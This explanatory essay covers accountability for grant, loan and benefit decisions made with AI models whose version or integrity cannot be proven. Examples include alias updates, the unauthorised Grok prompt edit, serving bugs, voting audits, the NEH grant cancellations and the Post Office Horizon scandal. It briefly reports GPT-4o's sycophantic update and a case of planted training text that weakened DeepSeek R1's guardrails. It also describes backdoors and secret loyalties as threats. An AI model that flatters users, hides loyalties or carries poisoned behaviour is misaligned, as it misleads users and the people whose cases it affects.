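# Accountability for decisions made with AI when no one can prove the model was unaltered

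## What "unaltered" means, and why an institution may be unable to show it

Public bodies and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide who gets a grant, a loan, a job interview or a place on a treatment list. People who lose out can often challenge the decision, and the institution must then account for it by giving reasons, submitting to review by someone else, and correcting any errors. Using an AI model makes this harder because the institution may not know exactly which model it used or whether anyone had changed it, and may have no way to find out afterwards.

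Most of the models in question are language models, which take in text and produce text. Each is built around a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, which means running the model on enormous quantities of data and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. In ordinary software, a security tool can flag an altered line of code, but weights contain no lines of code or handwritten rules. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that this makes tampering harder to find. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, whose weights do not change after release.

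A model's answer depends on its configuration as well as its weights. The configuration consists of the standing instructions that the model receives before every request (the "system prompt"), the filters that screen requests and answers, the documents and tools that the software supplies, and the settings for sampling, the step in which the software picks each next word. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the model calculates a probability for each possible next word and the software then chooses at random among the likelier ones. Two identical requests to an unchanged model can therefore produce different text, so a different answer does not prove that somebody changed the model or its configuration.

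An institution that uses a large commercial model usually does not hold the weights. The provider, the company that trains the model or runs it as a service, keeps them on computers it owns or rents. The customer's software sends a request over the internet through an API, specifies which model to use, and receives text back. Often the institution instead uses the model through a vendor, which sells a product with another company's model inside. Even one provider's service can be several installations under one name. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

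In a hypothetical case, a grants agency buys a scoring service from a vendor and uses it to score 12,000 applications over eight months. The agency keeps the scores and the trade name of the model that the vendor advertised. It keeps no requests, full outputs or version identifiers, and no record of what its staff did with each score. Then a rejected applicant asks whether the model was working as it should, and whether anyone had altered it.

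A model can be "altered" in two senses, and either could cause problems for the agency. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. A provider that announces an update and then installs it does not violate that standard. But the update still changes the model the agency tested before buying, so those tests may no longer apply.

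### Four questions

The applicant's complaint contains four questions, and people who argue about such cases often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

1. Which version of the model ran?
2. Was that the version the institution had approved?
3. Had someone tampered with the approved version before the institution approved it?
4. Did the model's output affect the decision?

Showing which version of a model ran requires a record more specific than its trade name. OpenAI's "GPT-4o" covers at least three dated snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. To show that the right version ran, the agency also needs an earlier record of which version it approved. If its staff tried the vendor's product and signed the contract without writing down the version, there would be no approved version to compare with even a perfect log of later use.

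Even if the model in use matches the approved one, the approved model could have been compromised from the start. An attacker might have given it a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions) or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to advance some actor's interests). Both the copy the agency tested and the copy it used would then have the same flaw. A vendor's truthful statement that it ran the approved version would not rule this out.

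The effect on the decision does not depend on the other three. If staff read every application in full and looked at the score only after deciding, a badly corrupted model may have harmed no one. If the agency automatically rejected every application below a cut-off, some applicants could have lost their grants because of a small update made in good faith. The agency's file does not show which way it used the score.

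### How a model changes

*The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, by the nonprofit research group tairc, describes a hypothetical agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, revised a safety rule or changed the tools available to the model. Providers have made all three kinds of change in practice. Chance could also explain the difference, or the test itself could be faulty. Unless somebody kept a lasting record of which version ran on each day, the agency has no way to tell these explanations apart.

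The most ordinary change is a new snapshot under an old name. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google moved its alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to a copy of its release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026). If the grants agency's vendor had used such an alias across one of those dates, the agency would have scored some applicants with one model and some with another, against the same cut-off.

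Even a model name that looks specific can be redirected to a different model. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek retired its V4-Flash model and temporarily sent requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash to keep customers' software running (DeepSeek, 2026). According to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026), DeepSeek had also planned to redirect requests for its larger V4-Pro model but dropped the plan before it took effect.

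*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update, shows how much a model can change in a week under the same name. OpenAI began putting a new version into ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the standing instructions to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who used GPT-4o daily that week could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected a subtle change. Its automated tests had looked good, though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

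In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early attempt to measure how far snapshots differ, comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. They found large differences, some for the better and some for the worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that public discussion of the study had confused behaviour with capability, because a different answer to one prompt, under one scoring method, does not show that a model has lost an ability. The study's programming test supports their objection. Code from the later versions at first seemed less likely to run, but did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. As tairc reads the episode, it shows only that a result for one snapshot does not automatically carry over to the next. That is still a problem for the grants agency, because a newer model that is no worse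 may give different results near the cut-off. OpenAI tells developers to expect such differences and classes them as backwards-compatible changes, which should not break a customer's software.

Editing the standing instructions is quicker, since it needs no training. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic on the social network X. Grok's replies that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit unauthorised in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company also admitted that someone had got round its review process for such edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’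 Glitches* (2025). In February 2025, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

Then in July, xAI itself changed the instructions, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Only the May edit, which was unauthorised, was a breach of integrity. Both edits used the same mechanism, and someone who saw only Grok's answers could not have told which one was authorised. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders can at least read what the company says they are.

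Well-meant edits can also do damage. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and that Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Customers who called the model directly through the API were not affected, because the fault was in the product around the model. The grants agency also uses a product built around a model, and the vendor can rewrite its own instructions at any time, however careful the provider is with the weights.

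Filters and routing are harder to see from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard that weakened the model's answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. (For biology and cybersecurity, the service openly passed the request to a less powerful model.) The model's documentation, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), listed the possible methods: rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs ("steering vectors"), and a kind of fine-tuning that typically adds a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude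 Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard on paper, so the case falls short of secret tampering. But a customer could not learn whether the safeguard had acted on a particular request, and an agency that funds computer science might conceivably have given the model an application that triggered it. The listed methods also let a provider change what the model does without changing its main weights, so an assurance that those weights have not changed does not establish that the model's behavior is unaltered.

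Sometimes a model's answers change without anyone intending it. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine rebalancing of traffic on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs, both from late August, disrupted how the software picked words, so an answer to an English question could have Thai characters in the middle. Anthropic took weeks to resolve the problems. Its tests missed them, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic suspected that one of the bugs had also affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

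If the provider could not be sure, a customer with only a list of scores is unlikely to be. The grants agency handles about 1,500 applications a month. At a rate of 0.8%, about a dozen a month would have gone to the wrong servers, and the agency could not tell which ones. Such faults still occur. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their image understanding. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected work. That advice helps only customers who can tell which work the bug affected.

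There is less public evidence of deliberate attacks on a model's training. Banerjee and Aarne give one case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on the text, and users could then get past its safety guardrails. It is alarming that one person could do this alone, but weakening a model's guardrails is quite different from biasing its judgement of grant applications. Unlike the edits to Grok, planted text compromises the model before release, so a customer who insists on the original snapshot still gets a compromised model.

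### What providers promise about versions

The simplest protection against unnoticed updates is to ask for a fixed snapshot by name, or "pin" it. Pinning is useful because a new version may do better on most measures but worse on some tasks, as OpenAI said in a 2023 statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. The large providers all offer fixed names, on different terms. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's model documentation, and Google's model documentation as it stood in July 2026.

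| Provider | Names that stay fixed | Names that can move | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every full model ID; updated weights get a new ID | Short aliases for some models older than the Claude 4.6 generation | 60 days for publicly released models |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Aliases such as chat-latest | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews |
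| Google | "Stable" names, which "usually don't change" | "Latest" names, after two weeks' notice by email | 2 weeks for previews |

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise. It says that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but it reserves the right to change the systems around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that such a change is the most likely cause. Pinning a Claude model therefore protects the agency against a new snapshot, but not against a new filter or a serving fault. Google's promise is weaker because it is qualified with "usually". A customer who relies on any of these statements is taking the provider's word for it.

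Pinning also works only until the provider retires the pinned version. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. Three months' notice is apparently less than the six-month minimum for generally available models, although OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline where safety or compliance requires one. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Otherwise, nobody outside the company can rerun an old application on the model. With sixty days' notice, a model that scored the grants agency's first applicants could be shut down well before the last of them received a decision they could appeal.

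The provider makes these promises to its direct customer, which in the grants case is the vendor. The vendor chooses between a pinned snapshot and an alias, and it gets the email when a model is about to be retired. It may also have useful records. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage broken down by API key and model. If the agency asked the vendor for that export, it might discover that two different models had been used over the eight months, but it still would not know which model had handled each of the 12,000 applications.

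## The view that a decision must stand on reasons independent of the model

An institution might defend a decision without defending the model. Suppose the grants agency rejected an application because it asked for more money than the scheme allows. The budget is in the application and the limit is in the published rules, so anyone can compare the two. The rejection would be correct whether the application's score came from the approved model, a newer one or one that an attacker had corrupted.

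If officials can justify every outcome like this, the agency does not need to find out which version of the model ran or whether anyone had tampered with it. It can defend its decisions using papers it already holds, without the vendor's help. This approach also covers mistakes unrelated to tampering, since an unaltered model can still misread an applicant's budget. An applicant in that position can respond to the agency's reasons, even though proof of the model's integrity would be no use to them.

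This standard is demanding, though, because the reasons must support the outcome without the score, and someone must have held them when the agency decided.

### Review on the record

American courts have reviewed agencies on roughly these terms since the 1940s. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission had based its order on earlier court decisions, which the Supreme Court thought it had misread. It offered better grounds in court, but the Court would uphold the order only on the grounds the Commission had used when making it. The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

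*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a motorway through a park in Memphis. The Transportation Secretary had approved it without formal findings, and the government defended the approval with statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court sent the case back for review on the full record that the Secretary had when he made the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a regulator had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its choice.

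English courts take a similar approach. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the council's letter gave one reason for turning away a homeless applicant, and a housing officer later gave the court another. The Court of Appeal refused to accept the new reason. English law excuses errors more readily when they did not affect the outcome, however. Since 2015 a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would not have been substantially different without the error. If an applicant had plainly exceeded the funding limit, an agency might use that rule even if its staff had relied on a corrupted score.

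Under the American rule, the grants agency could not wait for a complaint before looking for independent reasons. If staff rejected everything below the cut-off, the score was the reason. A later reading of the application might also support rejection, but that would be a new decision and could not justify the old one. The American rule can also protect a weak decision, because *Overton Park* discourages courts from questioning officials about their thinking when the written record already explains the result. An applicant may therefore struggle to show that staff relied on the score and wrote a respectable reason to hide it.

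These cases do not bind banks or employers, though some private bodies have narrower duties. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants specific reasons.

### How an election survives untrusted software

Computer scientists reached a similar position about voting machines. In a draft for American election standards, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that voting systems should be "software-independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software, accidental or planted, could not cause an undetectable change in the result. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system" and justifies it on the grounds that it is effectively impossible to prove that software this complex is free of errors that matter.

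As a test, Rivest imagines an adversary who can secretly replace every program in the system. If the adversary could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in memory fails, because a recount would just repeat what the machine recorded. Paper ballots read by an optical scanner pass:

1. The voter marks the ballot by hand, so a record of the vote exists before any software reads it.
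2. The scanner counts the ballots and reports a winner.
3. Officials keep the paper secure and check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted.
4. They draw ballots at random, and people read them.
5. They continue until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. If it never does, they count all the paper by hand, and that count replaces the scanner's.

The last two steps make up a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008. Its "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) presents a version that needs only multiplication. Suppose the scanners report that Ana beat Ben by 60% to 40%. The auditors start with 1 and multiply it by 1.2 for each ballot they draw for Ana and by 0.8 for each one for Ben (the reported shares divided by one half). For a risk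 limit of 5%, they stop when the number reaches 20.

If the reported result is right, this takes about 150 ballots on average. If the race was really a tie, ballots for Ana and Ben turn up equally often, so the average multiplier is 1. The number then behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game, which has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever growing from 1 to 20. If Ben won, the chance is even lower. The calculation doesn't depend on how the scanner works or who might have altered it.

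The same audit needs more ballots when a race is closer, about 15,000 on average at 51% to 49%. In November 2020, Georgia's presidential race was so close that officials counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand, which confirmed the winner.

The method depends on the paper. Some voters use a touch screen that prints their completed ballot, and Rivest counts this as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters will check the printout. Bernhard and colleagues tested that assumption in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), running a mock election in which 241 people used machines that changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of the voters looked at the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. An official who signs reasons that a model drafted is in much the same position as those voters,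 and the signature helps only if the official has checked the draft against something else.

### Which decisions have a paper ballot

If a decision rests on material the model did not produce and on a rule another person can apply to that material, people can check the decision without trusting the model, much as they can recount paper ballots without trusting the voting machine. Many decisions meet these conditions only in part.

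| Decision | Material that exists without the model | What another person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit refused because income is over the limit | Payslips and tax records | The whole decision |
| Grant application ranked below a cut-off | The application | Factual reasons, but not the exact rank |
| Taxpayer flagged as a likely fraudster | Returns and payments | The facts, but not the prediction |
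| Treatment based on an AI transcript of a consultation, with the recording deleted | Only what the people present remember | Very little |

The grants agency still has the applications, so it can recheck a budget or whether a document is missing, but merit is harder to recheck. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 medical research proposals and showed essentially no agreement on the same proposal. All 25 eventually won funding, which probably made them harder to tell apart. Still, many of the agency's disputes will be over applications close to the cut-off, where a new review may give a different result even if the model worked perfectly.

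Requiring independent reasons works less well for decisions about where to look. If a model picks which tax returns to inspect, the inspectors can justify each penalty from the taxpayer's own records, but nobody writes reasons for the returns the model passed over. If someone altered the model to protect a favoured company, the penalties would still be well justified and there would be no trace of the favour.

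Elections are also easier to audit because votes add up to a single result, which an audit can confirm from a sample. The grants agency made 12,000 separate decisions. A sample could show how often they were wrong, but not that any particular applicant outside the sample deserved to lose.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations and individual grant-holders sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* and a companion case. The trial judge, McMahon (2026), described how officials had chosen which grants to cancel in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

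Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the new administration did not want to fund. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the Executive Office of the President, then went through grants that the staff had rated as unconnected. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer that started with yes or no and was under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the applications.

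ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project with veterans in West Texas. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that the two DOGE men used to choose which grants to cancel. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers. He objected to some of the cancellations but told Fox it was "your decision", and the two men rejected his objections. Form letters then went out under McDonald's name, with no reasons specific to any project.

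The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or showed who had selected the grants or how. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record must include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the use of ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, if an officer at the grants agency read an application in full but also considered its score, the score would belong in the record, and leaving it out would not make the agency's reasons independent of the model.

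On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that the cancellations had penalised disfavoured viewpoints, in breach of the First Amendment, and had sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. The judge also found that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government could not blame ChatGPT, the judge held, because once officials adopt a model's classifications in an official action, the classifications are the government's own. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the companion case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

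The ruling partly supports the view, since the court did not need to know which version of ChatGPT had answered, or whether anyone had altered it, to find the cancellations unlawful. But a court can more easily strike down a decision without examining the model than uphold one, and here the government had no independent reasons to offer. McMahon also did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs ordinary review of agencies. The case therefore does not settle when a reason that began with a model is good enough to justify a decision.

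The plaintiffs were also fortunate that enough evidence survived. They complained that officials had let messages on the app Signal be deleted automatically. McMahon refused to impose a penalty, partly because the emails, spreadsheets and testimony had proved the case without those messages. If Fox had kept only a list of grants to cancel, the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence.

### What people see before they reason

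Voting software could influence people without miscounting any votes. Rivest gives the example of a touch screen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others. Software independence doesn't cover this kind of influence, because there is no correct result to protect until the voter has chosen. That gap may be tolerable for voting machines, but it could be most of the problem with AI models in offices.

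The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, describes how this could happen in government. When an official asks a model for policy options, the model has to list one first. When the official asks for evidence, the model selects which facts to present. If it writes a first draft, that draft can steer even someone who revises it heavily. At the grants agency, a model might summarise an application and leave out the applicant's best work. An officer who then writes "weak track record" is giving a sincere reason, and another person could find the mistake only by opening the application.

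Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied it with 528 people who chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. With no advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

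Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

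In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can change what people think as they write. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted towards it.

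*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) describes a task closer to government work, in which 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city budget among four services after consulting a chatbot. People with a partisan chatbot moved their budgets in its direction, even when it leaned against their own party.

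These were short tasks with little at stake. An official who knows the rules and must answer to colleagues may be harder to sway, though one with forty files to clear before the weekend may be easier. Either way, putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US government advisory body, Karanicolas (2024) calls this safeguard unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

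### Blind review and reasons written first

Supporters of the view can reply that people in these experiments reasoned after the model had influenced them, and that an institution can change that order. Officials could write down their own assessment before they see the model's, or a second official could decide the case from the original papers without seeing the score or the first official's conclusion.

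Writing down reasons before seeing the model's advice reduces reliance on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Fewer people followed wrong advice when the design made them think before they got it, for instance by deciding for themselves first, than when the design simply showed the advice with an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so an agency should expect its staff to look for ways round them.

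Good advice loses some of its influence too. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An institution that bought a model because it is more accurate than its staff would therefore lose some of that benefit. The loss may be acceptable in exchange for a decision the institution can defend, but supporters of this view should acknowledge it.

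The best evidence for blind second review comes from fingerprint examination. Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners declared a match in 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people, and missed 7.5% of the true matches. The researchers compared independent judgments of the same pairs and found that a second examiner would have caught every false match and most of the missed matches.

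Unlike a fingerprint comparison, a judgment of a grant application's merit may have no right answer. If two blind readers disagree about an application, the agency learns that the case was close but may learn nothing about the model. Blind review is therefore most useful for decisions that can already be checked against evidence independent of the model. A second reading of all 12,000 applications would also use up much of the time the scoring service was meant to save, so the agency could reserve blind review for rejections near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest.

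Both methods fail if the model influences the reasons indirectly. A second reader who works from the model's summary, or asks another product built on the same model, is not independent of it. An officer who wrote reasons first will need to prove it later, so the agency's system has to save them with a timestamp before it displays the score.

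## The view that a system is presumed sound until someone shows a fault

Blind second readings and reasons written in advance take time, and they may settle little when the decision rests on a fraud prediction or a close ranking on merit. Some people would therefore let an institution rely on its model until someone produces a sign that it went wrong. Until then, the institution would not need separate reasons for its decisions or proof that nobody had altered the model.

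Institutions already presume that nearly everything else they use is sound until someone shows a fault. The grants agency does not prove that its email system delivered every application intact or that its spreadsheet sorted the scores correctly, and it could not prove that nobody had ever interfered with either. At best it could show that it had looked for interference and found none. A determined challenger could then question the software used for that check, so at some point everyone has to stop checking and trust something.

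Most tools are also right most of the time. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, requiring proof every time means that nearly all the effort goes to decisions with nothing wrong. If establishing the state of the model took an hour per application, 12,000 applications would take about seven people a year. Applicants could demand proof with almost no effort or expense, so everyone who lost would have a reason to do so, however hopeless their application. They could also use these demands to delay the winners, who need to hire staff and start work.

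This is a good argument for not demanding proof every time, but it assumes that when something goes wrong, the person harmed will be able to find a sign of it.

### Presumptions about officials and machines

American courts give officials this kind of trust, which they call the "presumption of regularity". In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the government tried to undo its own cheap sale of thousands of seized German patents, arguing that the officials involved had been deceived. The Supreme Court let the sale stand because courts presume that public officers have done their duty properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. In *Overton Park*, the case about the Memphis motorway, the Court kept the presumption but held that it does not shield a decision from thorough review.

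The presumption can also stop a challenger from getting evidence. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants accused of dealing crack cocaine suspected that prosecutors had chosen them because of their race, and asked for the government's files. The Supreme Court would not order disclosure until they produced some evidence that prosecutors had not charged people of other races in the same position. A rejected grant applicant could likewise need evidence of a fault to obtain the records that would reveal it.

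The presumption covers public officers, so it might support assuming that the agency's staff read the applications they signed for. It gives much less support for assuming that a private vendor ran the approved snapshot on servers the agency never saw.

English courts have similarly long presumed that a machine, such as a speedometer or a set of traffic lights, was working unless someone gave evidence that it wasn't. Parliament at first chose the opposite rule for computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-produced documents from criminal trials unless the party relying on them met two conditions, which the Ministry of Justice quotes in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). First, there had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. Second, the computer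 had to have been working properly, or any fault must not have affected the document.

This requirement was less demanding in practice than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till rolls, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the tills had been working.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought most computer errors came from what people typed in, which the section did not address, and that growing networks had made its conditions harder to meet. The Post Office, which prosecuted its own cases, had complained that prosecutions might fail on technicalities, and it "got its way", in the words of the Law Society Gazette. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000, and the courts went back to presuming that the computer was working. In principle, the presumption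 is easy to rebut. According to the ministry, once someone shows that the software may not have been functioning correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they had to record every sale in Horizon, an accounting system the Post Office bought from the computer company Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster compared the cash in the safe with Horizon's figure. If the cash fell short, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt.

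An operator who disputed the figure still had to declare the accounts correct to open the next morning. Some signed for money they did not have, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting. It accused others of theft or fraud. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 branch operators on evidence from Horizon, according to the Gazette. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, using the right of any person or company in England to start a prosecution.

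Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, faced a charge of stealing about £36,000, although the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft. To avoid prison, Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting and repaid the money. Lee Castleton, a branch operator in Yorkshire, refused to pay a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself when the Post Office sued in 2006. Castleton had signed the accounts, so the judge required him to show they were wrong. He couldn't, and legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him.

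Some operators suspected that somebody else was changing their accounts. The Post Office denied that this was possible, and as late as 2015 it said publicly that neither its staff nor Fujitsu's could edit the transactions branches had recorded.

About 550 branch operators sued as a group, and in December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser decided the technical questions in *Bates v Post Office*. He found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The two sides' expert witnesses agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser described the first version, in use until 2010, as "not remotely robust". Its replacement was somewhat better at first, and the version in use from 2017 was much better.

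One bug came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The operator recorded an £8,000 cash delivery, but the screen did not clear. She pressed the key again, and Horizon counted the same money four times, creating a £24,000 shortfall. When Fujitsu searched its records, it found 112 possible cases at 88 branches over the previous five years.

Fraser also found that the denials about remote access were untrue. Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit and delete branch data without the operator's knowledge, and under the old system they could make the change look like the operator's own work. Notes of a 2010 meeting between the Post Office and Fujitsu show that they discussed correcting one bug by changing branch figures remotely. The notes include a warning that this might lead to questions about "tampering".

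Most of these interventions were probably meant to repair the accounts. Nobody can now say how many there were or whether all of them were correct, because until July 2015 Fujitsu's log of the users with the most access recorded when they signed in and out but not what they changed.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants, including Hamilton. It held that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a certain loss and had left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. The court concluded that in cases that depended on Horizon, a fair trial had not been possible and the Post Office's decision to prosecute was itself an affront to justice.

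Other appeals followed slowly, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. Parliament then passed an Act, in force from 24 May 2024, that quashed hundreds more at once in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own Act. Ministers accepted that the UK Act would clear some guilty people, because there was no other quick way to sort the cases. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

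### Why the accused could not show a fault

In theory, each of these defendants could have defeated the presumption by showing that Horizon might have been faulty. But even an expert could not show this without records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a defence expert when she stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon, but the judge let the trial go ahead without it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the Post Office, the jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. One of the Post Office's lawyers then wrote to colleagues that the result might discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". Defenders of the presumption warn that people will challenge systems as a tactic. The Post Office evidently saw challenges to Horizon that way, but Misra's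 was correct about what had gone wrong.

The best evidence was Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which held thousands of entries by its engineers describing faults and how to work around them. During the group lawsuit, the Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then called it a red herring and argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. Fujitsu also kept a detailed record of what each branch had typed, but the Post Office often prosecuted without asking for it.

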